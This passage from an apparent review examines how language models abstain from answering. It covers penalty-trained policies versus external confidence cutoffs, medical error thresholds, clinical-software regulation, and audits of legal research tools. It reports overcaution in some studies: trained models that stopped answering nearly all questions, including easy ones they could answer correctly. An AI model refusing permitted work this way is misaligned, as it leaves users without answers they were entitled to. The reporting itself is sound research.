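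The trained tendency to abstain carried over to the new kind of question, and each model's accuracy exceeded the cutoff implied by its penalty. But coverage fell steeply because the underlying model had too little medical knowledge. A specialist model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on more than 99% of both sets. Before penalty training, stating a penalty of 5 instead of 1 in the prompt had changed the model's abstention rate on MedMCQA only from 6.6% to 5.9%. This experiment had no external cutoff for comparison.

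### One model that is told the penalty

Training a separate model for each penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on MATH with a randomly chosen penalty stated in each prompt. It abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the models trained for a single penalty. A model trained at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained on random penalties.

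They explain that a model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same expected reward as if it were trained at the average penalty, so a single compromise policy is easy to learn first, and training may stop there. They also suggest that a small model may lack the capacity to handle every penalty at once.

He and colleagues trained a single model to follow stated cutoffs, which is evidence against a firm capacity limit. They scaled down the rewards at high penalties, but Mohamadi and colleagues did not. As a result, problems with a penalty of 10 in the Mohamadi study could produce learning signals eleven times as large as those from problems with no penalty, and may have dominated the training.

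### Adjusting risk with a cascade

An operator can adjust the risk without retraining by choosing how many specialists to include in a cascade. The strictest specialist gets each question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the next strictest, and the system returns the first answer any of them gives. The table shows the results on MATH. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the highest error penalty at which adding that specialist is worthwhile.

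| Specialists, by training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Model calls per question | Worth adding if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 | – |
| 10, 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 7.5 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 4.7 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 0.5 |

The last specialist adds about two wrong answers for every right one, so including it makes sense only when errors matter little. A majority vote over 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty was slightly more accurate than the full cascade (91.1% against 90.0%), but used ten times as many calls.

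The cascade offers only five settings and does little to improve the answers at most of them. The first two specialists together perform almost exactly like the penalty-5 specialist alone. The cascade's main benefit is that one installed system can serve several operators with different needs.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking the same specialist again whenever it abstained. With up to 64 attempts, the penalty-1 specialist's right answers on the logic puzzles rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but its wrong answers also rose, to about 7%. Repeated asking weakens the cutoff because a model that abstains on nine attempts out of ten will almost certainly answer at least once in 64.

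### Comparing the methods at equal coverage

A trained policy may make fewer errors because it gives better answers or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold. A third study, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separates these two reasons. It compares trained policies and external cutoffs at the same coverage, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. The policies came from R-Tuning, TruthRL and the method in *UCPO* (2026), which changes how training rewards abstention so that models do not learn to claim uncertainty about everything.

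The external cutoffs used two scores. One was semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten extra sampled answers are spread across groups with different meanings. The other came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Trained policy | Its selective risk | Original model, cutoff on semantic entropy | Model trained for accuracy, cutoff on a probe |
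|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| *UCPO* | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

TruthRL beat an external cutoff on the original model, but it was no better than a cutoff on semantic entropy at choosing what to withhold. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a cutoff on semantic entropy, 74.8% for P(True) and 59.5% for token probability. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which ordinary training for accuracy also provides. Training the model for accuracy first and then applying a cutoff to a probe gave a lower selective risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by an average of 1.5 percentage points. This lead came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points.

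Again, changing the reward for abstaining had little effect on TruthRL's coverage, which varied by less than five points in eight of the nine settings. On two of the three question sets, TruthRL with a probe was sometimes better at low coverage than accuracy training with a probe.

### What accounts for the different results

The trivia and mathematics experiments tested different alternatives. Terven and colleagues trained policies on several stated cutoffs at once, so their policies were more like the weak single model of Mohamadi and colleagues than like a specialist. One version used a fixed reward based on a cutoff of 0.75, but it also scored below zero at that cutoff on the 200-question panel, while the selector scored 0.047.

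Each reinforcement-learning run on trivia used 504 questions and about 12,000 sampled responses, while a MATH specialist could use about 300,000 responses over its 150 updates. The trivia results are therefore weak evidence about the limits of longer training.

The kind of task may also matter. Training with a penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to check its mathematics, but practice on other trivia questions helps much less with a fact that the model never learned. This would favour trained policies on mathematics and external cutoffs on factual questions, but no experiment has tested both methods on both kinds of question.

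The outcome also depends on the quality of the score and the size of the penalty. A specialist easily beats a cutoff on coarse stated confidence, but a selector or semantic entropy is harder for the trained policy to beat than P(True), the score used for Moon's external cutoff. On MATH, the specialists had a large lead only at a penalty of 10, and the stricter cutoff in the trivia experiment corresponds to a penalty of 5.7.

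The mix of training questions can determine whether a trained policy works. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture chosen so that answering everything would lose points. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering on a set of 500 easier questions fell from 1 to below 0.01, although it still got at least 94% of them right when forced to answer. This did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. They recommend training a confidence score and applying a cutoff afterwards, which raised coverage from 47% to about 80%. A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering, but it recovered after more than 6,000 updates.

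A newer method, proposed in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trains confidence scores for the decisions operators will make with them. For each of several error tolerances, it finds the cutoff that gives the most coverage across a batch of questions. It then rewards the model for confidence above the cutoff when an answer is correct and below it when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer with moderate confidence can therefore earn a reward under a strict tolerance, where it would be withheld, and a penalty under a lenient one, where it would be released. The cutoff stays outside the model, but training focuses on the confidence levels where operators need accuracy.

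### What each arrangement costs

| Arrangement | Computation per question | Storage | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained policy | One response | One model | Training questions with known answers | Weights, or a developer who offers the right version |
| Cascade of specialists | 1 to 5 responses (1.6 on average on MATH) | One set of weights per penalty | The same training questions for every penalty | Same as above |
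| Cutoff on token probabilities | One response | One model | A calibration set | Token probabilities |
| Cutoff on semantic entropy | About 11 responses, plus comparisons of their meaning | One model, plus one to compare answers | A calibration set | Text only |
| Cutoff on a probe | One response and a small calculation | One model and a small classifier | Thousands of graded answers, plus a calibration set | Internal activity |
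| Cutoff on a learned selector | One response and a second model pass to score it | One model and a selector | Thousands of graded answers, plus a calibration set | Text of the answers, and weights for the selector |

A single trained policy takes the least compute to run, but the operator has to train another one for each new penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained five medical specialist models with only 1.7 billion parameters each. Each model took 21.5 to 33 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), for a total of 138. On a single machine, Terven and colleagues spent 1.8 hours preparing the answers and 1.9 hours training three selectors. Their 12 reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours.

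Five separate copies of a model with 4 billion parameters need about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing each specialist as a small set of extra weights would reduce this. A cascade also makes users wait longest on hard questions, because each specialist has to finish before the next one starts.

Operators need labelled answers from their own setting to check the error rate of any arrangement. They also need them to choose an external cutoff or to train a probe or selector, and a probe may need new labels after an update to the answering model. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, training for accuracy often weakened Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals, while a probe refitted to the new model remained fairly stable.

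An operator who uses a model through an API usually can't train specialists or read the model's internal activity, so the remaining options are scores that need only text or a selector built on a separate open model.

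## Clinical studies and how much error medicine can accept

Medicine has no single acceptable error rate from which an operator could derive a cutoff, because the harm of a wrong answer, the value of a right one and the harm of not answering vary by question. Clinical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a method that compares tests across a range of priorities instead of against one acceptable error rate.

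### A threshold is a ratio of harms

Decision curve analysis starts from the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the ratio at a threshold of 20% as 4 to 1.

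The right threshold varies even among patients with the same disease. A man with young children may want a biopsy even if his risk is low, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait. The threshold also depends on the treatment. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it lowered that risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

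For a given threshold *p*, the net benefit of a test is

(true positives − false positives × *p*/(1 − *p*)) / number of patients.

In the hypothetical study of Vickers and colleagues, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer. One test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, so among 1,000 men it finds 40 cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. The table shows the net benefit calculated from these figures, in cancers found per 1,000 men.

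| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies as bad as one missed cancer | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52.6 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 17.5 | 0 |

The test makes the same mistakes in every row, but a doctor with a threshold of 5% should ignore it and biopsy everyone, while the other two doctors should use it.

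Net benefit is calculated the same way as the score for answering or abstaining. Right answers replace true positives, wrong answers replace false positives, and the error penalty *L* is the odds at the cutoff. The always-abstain baseline corresponds to biopsying nobody. Biopsy thresholds are low because an unnecessary biopsy does less harm than a missed cancer, but cutoffs for medical answers are usually high because a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

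Researchers still have to choose which thresholds to examine. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% for prostate biopsy because they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before acting. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 heart-disease study, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, covers 5% to 50%, so a missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms at the lowest threshold and one at the highest. These ranges are judgements about reasonable priorities, not measurements of how much error patients accept.

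### A drug dose and a patient's question

The same reasoning gives cutoffs for two medical questions. The point values here are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic.

A hospital doctor asks for the dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys. A right answer saves a few minutes of looking up the dose, which counts as 1 point. A wrong dose that reaches the patient loses 1,000 points on average, but a pharmacist catches nine wrong doses in ten. The expected penalty *L* is therefore 100, and the confidence cutoff, *L*/(1 + *L*), is 0.99.

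A patient asks why they need blood pressure tablets when they feel well. A right answer again counts as 1 point. A wrong answer loses 2 points for the confusion it causes. One wrong answer in 100 also leads the patient to stop the tablets, which loses another 200 points. So *L* is 2 + 200/100 = 4, and the cutoff is 0.8.

Abstaining has its own consequences. If its value is *A*, the cutoff becomes (*A* + *L*)/(1 + *L*), as derived earlier.

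| Situation | *L* | *A* | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose, pharmacist checks, no hurry | 100 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Dose, nobody checks, no hurry | 1,000 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Dose, pharmacist checks, delay is harmful | 100 | −20 | 0.792 |
| Dose, nobody checks, delay is harmful | 1,000 | −20 | 0.979 |
| Patient's question, abstaining has no effect | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Patient's question, patient turns to a worse source | 4 | −0.5 | 0.70 |
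| Patient's question, a nurse answers instead | 4 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Urgency lowers the cutoff much more when a pharmacist checks the dose than when nobody does, because an unchecked mistake does far more harm than a delay. An operator who adds a check can therefore safely lower the cutoff without changing the model.

The same hospital system could receive both questions within an hour. A model trained to a cutoff of 0.8 would give the doctor doses with a one-in-five chance of being wrong, while one trained to a cutoff of 0.99 would withhold most of the answers that are good enough for the patient.

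### Counting errors and weighing harm

These penalties are averages over very different mistakes. Suppose one dosing system makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers, all of them small deviations with a penalty of 5 points each. A second system makes five errors in 1,000 answers. Four are equally small, but the fifth is a tenfold overdose with a penalty of 1,000 points. The second system's selective risk of 0.5% would look excellent in a published table, and it makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but it does about ten times the harm (1,020 points against 100).

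Statistical guarantees can cover harm as well as error counts. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends these guarantees from right-or-wrong errors to errors that vary in size, with an example that releases predictions of health outcomes while keeping the total squared error low. Squared error penalises large mistakes more than small ones but treats an overdose and an equally large underdose alike, so a hospital would need its own measure of harm.

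Such guarantees also require many labelled questions when a rare error could be disastrous. The conformal rule described earlier adds 1 to the number of calibration errors, in case the next answer is wrong. If the rule limits average harm instead, it has to add the worst possible harm to the total harm from those errors. With a worst case of 1,000 points and a target of 1 point per question, the operator needs at least 999 labelled questions, even if the system makes no mistakes on them. A target of 0.1 points requires at least 9,999.

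Most clinical tests of language models only count errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), doctors used the label "incorrect" both for answers that were too vague and for statements that could be unsafe.

### Whether models abstain when a doctor would

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (January 2026), Machcha, Yerra and colleagues tested whether models decline medical questions that lack necessary information. They used 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial collection for medical training. Each question appeared in four versions: the original, the original with an added option to abstain, the original without its most informative fact, and a version with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose the fact to remove. The models included small and medium-sized open ones from the Llama,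 Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, and four GPT models.

The table shows some of the results on AMBOSS when the models answered without examples or step-by-step reasoning. All questions included the option to abstain.

| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact missing | Right, complete question | Right, fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 63.6% | 48.6% |
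| Phi-4 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.3% | 21.1% | 48.0% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 45.4% | 34.3% | 24.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B abstained often, but mostly because it was given the option. Removing the key fact raised its abstention rate by only nine percentage points. GPT-4.1 never abstained, and its results on the incomplete questions are better than always abstaining only if the error penalty is below about 1.5.

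GPT-4.1's probabilities did reflect the missing information. Machcha and colleagues used a conformal method to find how many options a model must list to include the right one 90% of the time. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4.1 needed an average of 2.4 options for complete questions and 3.3 for incomplete ones. An external cutoff could use this difference, even though it did not show in the model's choices. But when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average was 5.1 for both, so the signal depends on how the operator prompts the model.

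Human annotators also examined 50 questions with answers from Qwen models. They judged that a clinician would abstain, ask for more information or order tests in 38 of the 49 incomplete questions they labelled. The model abstained in five of those 38 cases (13%) and in two of the other 11 (18%). Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily, because five of its seven abstentions were appropriate. But 78% of the questions called for abstention, so abstaining on seven at random would have been appropriate about as often. Seven abstentions are also too few to show that the model can choose the right cases.

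Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. They removed the right option from medical exam questions and added "I abstain", described as a safety-critical choice. Every other option was then wrong, so abstaining was the best choice if wrong answers carried any penalty. Leading models rarely abstained, even when they saw only the options and not the question.

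### Doctors as a comparison

Philipp and colleagues compared models directly with doctors, although the task was grading answers rather than giving them. Ten doctors and nine models judged the same answers, which five language models had given to German medical questions. The graders could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge.

The doctors' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Two of the best model graders, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two models that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, were also the least accurate graders, and their abstention rates were only weakly related to the doctors' ratings of difficulty.

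The doctors also differed greatly in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, the middle half of their abstention rates ran from 7% to 41%. Some of this variation may reflect their specialties, since a neurologist has good reason to decline a question about children's medicine. But with rates this varied, "abstain when a doctor would" does not define a single cutoff.

Individual doctors agreed with the majority of their colleagues on 88.3% of the answers they judged, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the doctors' majority on 87.8%. The doctors were grading written answers, not treating patients, so their 12% disagreement is not a rate of medical error. But an operator who relies on one doctor's labels cannot credibly certify an error rate of 1%, because individual doctors disagree with the majority far more often than that.

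### Optional abstention and external cutoffs

Letting a model abstain does little to improve the accuracy of the answers it still gives. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) tested 23 models that had to decide without written reasoning. It compared each model's results with and without an added "abstain" option on 2,501 questions about diagnosis, treatment and similar judgements. The table shows accuracy averaged over six datasets. The third column covers only the questions that the model still answered when it could abstain.

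| Model | Accuracy without the option, all questions | Accuracy without the option, questions still answered | Abstained | Accuracy with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 80.1% | 80.9% | 4.2% | 80.7% |
| StartLux-27B | 78.9% | 79.7% | 5.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.9% | 73.4% | 2.3% | 74.1% |
| Jev-1.14 | 76.8% | 77.4% | 4.4% | 77.3% |

StartLux-27B abstained on questions on which it was less accurate than average, which should have raised its accuracy by 0.8 points. But the option to abstain also made some of its other answers worse, and its accuracy fell overall. An external cutoff cannot have this side effect, because it leaves the answers unchanged.

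Du and colleagues also tried external cutoffs on Jev, a commercial model that scores a list of possible answers instead of writing text. At a cutoff of 0.9, two versions of Jev answered 40% to 42% of 8,742 medical questions, but only about 80% of those answers were right. The researchers then asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option and rescaled the results to add up to 1. At the same cutoff, Jev answered 19% to 25% of the questions, and 90% to 97% of those answers were right. The change also improved Jev's ranking but worsened that of another model, D3-27B, so an operator has to test the scoring method on the model in use.

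A system for choosing epilepsy drugs shows the same trade-off. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports how often the system's top recommendation matched the reference at several confidence levels in two groups of patients. The last column of the table gives the error penalty below which giving the released answers is better on average than never answering.

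| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Worth using if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy drugs, group A | 56% | 14% | 6 |
| Epilepsy drugs, group A | 33% | 6% | 16 |
| Epilepsy drugs, group B | 56% | 8% | 12 |
| Epilepsy drugs, group B | 40% | 4% | 24 |
| Jev, original scores, cutoff 0.9 | 40–42% | about 20% | 4 |
| Jev, yes-or-no scores, cutoff 0.9 | 19–25% | 3–10% | 9 to 32 |
| Jev, yes-or-no scores, most confident 5% | 5% | 0.5–0.7% | 144 to 216 |

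Only the last row would suit the hospital doctor's question, which carries a penalty of 100. Its 437 answers include two or three errors, and that is still too few answers to certify a selective risk of 1% with 95% confidence. Similarly, the medical models trained with Reinforced Hesitation became accurate under strict penalties only by declining nearly every question.

In group A of the epilepsy study, relaxing the cutoff to raise coverage from 33% to 56% added about three correct recommendations for every wrong one. That is a poor ratio when the wrong drug can cause seizures or serious side effects, but it may be acceptable if a specialist reviews every recommendation. At 56% coverage, the error rate in group A was almost twice that in group B, so a hospital cannot set its cutoff from another hospital's results.

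Averages across medical fields can mislead in the same way. With Jev's yes-or-no scores and a cutoff of 0.9, between 70% and 78% of the released answers came from two of the 15 datasets, and Jev was already more than 94% accurate on both. Two hard datasets contributed no answers. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of models' uncertainty depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that when easy and hard questions share one cutoff, a larger calibration set does not equalize their error rates.

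A confidence score may also be no lower when a patient is unusual. Maximin Lange, who tested language models on medical cases, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that a model would give a patient from an unfamiliar context the same numeric confidence as a textbook case. A cutoff on that score could not separate the two.

### Asking for more information

A doctor who is unsure can do more than answer or decline. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let models make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or pass the case to a clinician. They made 200 cases by presenting each of 50 synthetic patients four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the patient's information revealed. They tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

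At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. When all the information was visible, Qwen still asked for more in half the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

Yang and Wu compared Qwen's results when it had the three choices with its results when it could only diagnose or abstain. The totals in the table are calculated from their published rates.

| Choices offered to Qwen | Right | Wrong | No diagnosis | Selective risk |
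|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 | 23% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 | 28% |

With the extra choices, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses, but it made new mistakes elsewhere and lost 43 of its 105 right ones. If passing on a case carries no penalty, the policy with the extra choices scores higher only when the error penalty is above 13.5, and both policies then score below zero. The extra choices compare even less well if passing on a case delays treatment. Yang and Wu warn that unnecessary referrals could delay care or add to clinicians' workload.

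Letting Qwen choose its own question did not clearly help either. It made a diagnosis after 68% of the questions it chose and 57% of questions chosen at random, but about two-thirds of the diagnoses were right in both cases. The extra information may have led Qwen to make a diagnosis more often without making it more accurate. All the patients were synthetic and Qwen could ask only one question, so results in real consultations might be better or worse.

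### What exam questions leave out

An exam question normally contains all the necessary facts and lists a few possible answers, one of which is right. A patient may mention the important symptom last or not at all, and there is no list of answers to choose from. Philipp and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the performance of medical language models fell by 39% when the researchers removed the options and asked for open answers. A cutoff calibrated on multiple-choice questions would probably let through many more errors in free conversation.

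Removing a fact from an exam question makes the question more realistic, but it doesn't show what a clinician should do next. Yang and Wu note that their dataset labels the diagnosis but not whether diagnosing, asking or deferring was the best action. The tests also measure one decision at a time, so they don't show whether a pharmacist would have caught the mistake, how long a referral would have taken, or whether the patient would have followed the advice. The cutoffs for the drug dose and the patient's question depended on these factors, which even a perfect exam result cannot provide.

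### Rules for clinical software

American law does not set an error rate for clinical decision support, the software that helps clinicians with diagnosis and treatment. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts that Congress exempted some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, among other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must also address health professionals and let them independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A chatbot that gives treatment advice to patients therefore does not qualify. A confidence score alone probably would not satisfy the review condition, because it does not show the basis for the recommendation.

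On 6 January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation of these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had required software to offer more than one option. The agency will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). Such software still technically counts as a regulated product, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against it (Medmarc, *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*). The agency did not define "clinically appropriate". The guidance also never mentions artificial intelligence (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

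The new policy gives developers a reason to build in some form of abstention. When several treatments are reasonable, software that relies on the policy would have to list them or decline to choose. But this kind of abstention depends on how many reasonable treatments exist, not on how likely the answer is to be right.

For software that does count as a device, the choice of cutoff matters more. Sensitivity (the share of diseased patients that a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears) change with the cutoff, so evidence gathered at one cutoff does not establish performance at another. A manufacturer that ships a fixed cutoff can test that one setting. If hospitals can move the cutoff, the manufacturer needs evidence for every setting it allows, or has to limit the range. The FDA now offers less guidance on such evidence, because on 7 January 2026 it also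 withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

Philipp and colleagues note that clinical AI in the European Union may fall under both the high-risk provisions of the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation based on clinical evidence that is sufficient for the product's intended use, so a manufacturer would have to justify the cutoff for a dosing tool separately from the cutoff for a tool that explains blood pressure tablets.

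## Audits of legal research tools and records of errors in court

Independent evidence about legal AI comes from audits of commercial products and from court decisions about faulty filings. Audits measure how often a tool's answers are wrong, while court decisions record some of the wrong answers that users did not catch.

### The Stanford audit

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the companies that have long dominated American legal research. Each tool searches a legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

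The researchers registered 202 questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers ran them through the tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

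They counted a response as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. For example, an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Accurate responses were correct and cited valid sources. Incomplete responses declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates and leave out incomplete responses.

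| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Selective risk | Worth using if *L* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 3.8 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 1.3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 1.2 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same marginal error rate, 17%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would think them equally safe. But Ask Practical Law AI gave less than a third as many accurate answers, and nearly half of the answers it did give were wrong. (Some incomplete responses were correct but lacked citations, so counting them as answers would lower the selective risk.)

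Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it often had nothing to draw on. That probably caused these non-answers, rather than a strict confidence cutoff. Abstaining for lack of sources does not filter out doubtful answers. Magesh and colleagues conclude, in the version published in 2025, that answers from the two Thomson Reuters tools were "not significantly more trustworthy" than those of GPT-4, which had no database.

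Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include a false statement. Several times it stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out those to cases marked as bad law. If so, the false claim stays in the answer, but the reader loses the citation that would expose it.

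With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The researchers designed the questions to find errors that a database search does not prevent, so error rates in everyday use may be lower.

### Later tests

The audit covers products that the vendors have since replaced or extended. According to LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?*, the audit predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

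In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported better results for other products. Three legal tools and ChatGPT answered 79% to 81% of 210 research questions accurately, while lawyers working without AI averaged 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did test those two vendors on surveys of state law, with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. Westlaw AI was right on 58% and Lexis+ AI on 64%. Lexis+ AI wrongly reported a provision only 97 times, against 596 for Westlaw AI, but it found only 29% of the provisions that exist, against Westlaw AI's 91%. It missed the rest by leaving states off its list. A lawyer reading a fifty-state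 survey takes a missing state to have no such law, so leaving a state out amounts to answering "no", often wrongly.

The true accuracy of both products may be somewhat higher, because the government lawyers who supplied the answer key had missed some provisions. Afane and colleagues corrected the key only when they rechecked STARA, a research tool some of them had helped build, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%.

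In October 2026, Demir tested whether models abstain when the right legal authority is missing from the options (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). Each of 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage was citing. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none". Six ordinary language models picked a holding anyway in 38% to 86% of these cases. Jev, the model that scores options instead of writing text, did so in 30%, the lowest rate.

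Jev's caution was less useful than that figure suggests. The table gives results per hundred questions, calculated from Demir's published rates.

| Model | Right holdings cited | Wrong holdings cited | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 19 | 24% |
| Jev | 42 | 18 | 30% |
| pplx-decider (also scores options) | 59 | 26 | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 48 | 52% |

Jev cited about as many wrong holdings as Gemini but far fewer right ones, because it abstained on 26% of the questions that had a right answer and still made mistakes on others. These totals depend on Demir's choice to remove the right holding from 31% of the questions, and nobody knows how often the right holding is missing in real research.

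Combining two models worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions, while unnecessary referrals to a human rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. If it is ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of this ratio for legal research.

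Demir reports that *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

### What the court record counts

The legal scholar Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It leaves out most unproven allegations. On 19 October 2026 it contained 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir. In 933 cases, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month.

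People without a lawyer account for much of the total. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites an April 2026 count of 1,345 incidents involving 803 self-represented litigants, 509 lawyers and 16 judges. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that filers most often used chatbots, but the tool is unidentified in many of Charlotin's entries.

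The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The 2,203 faulty filings would be 2.2% of 100,000 filings but only 0.02% of 10 million. The count also omits mistakes that lawyers corrected before filing and mistakes that no judge or opponent noticed, and it probably includes a larger share of invented cases than of subtle misreadings of real ones.

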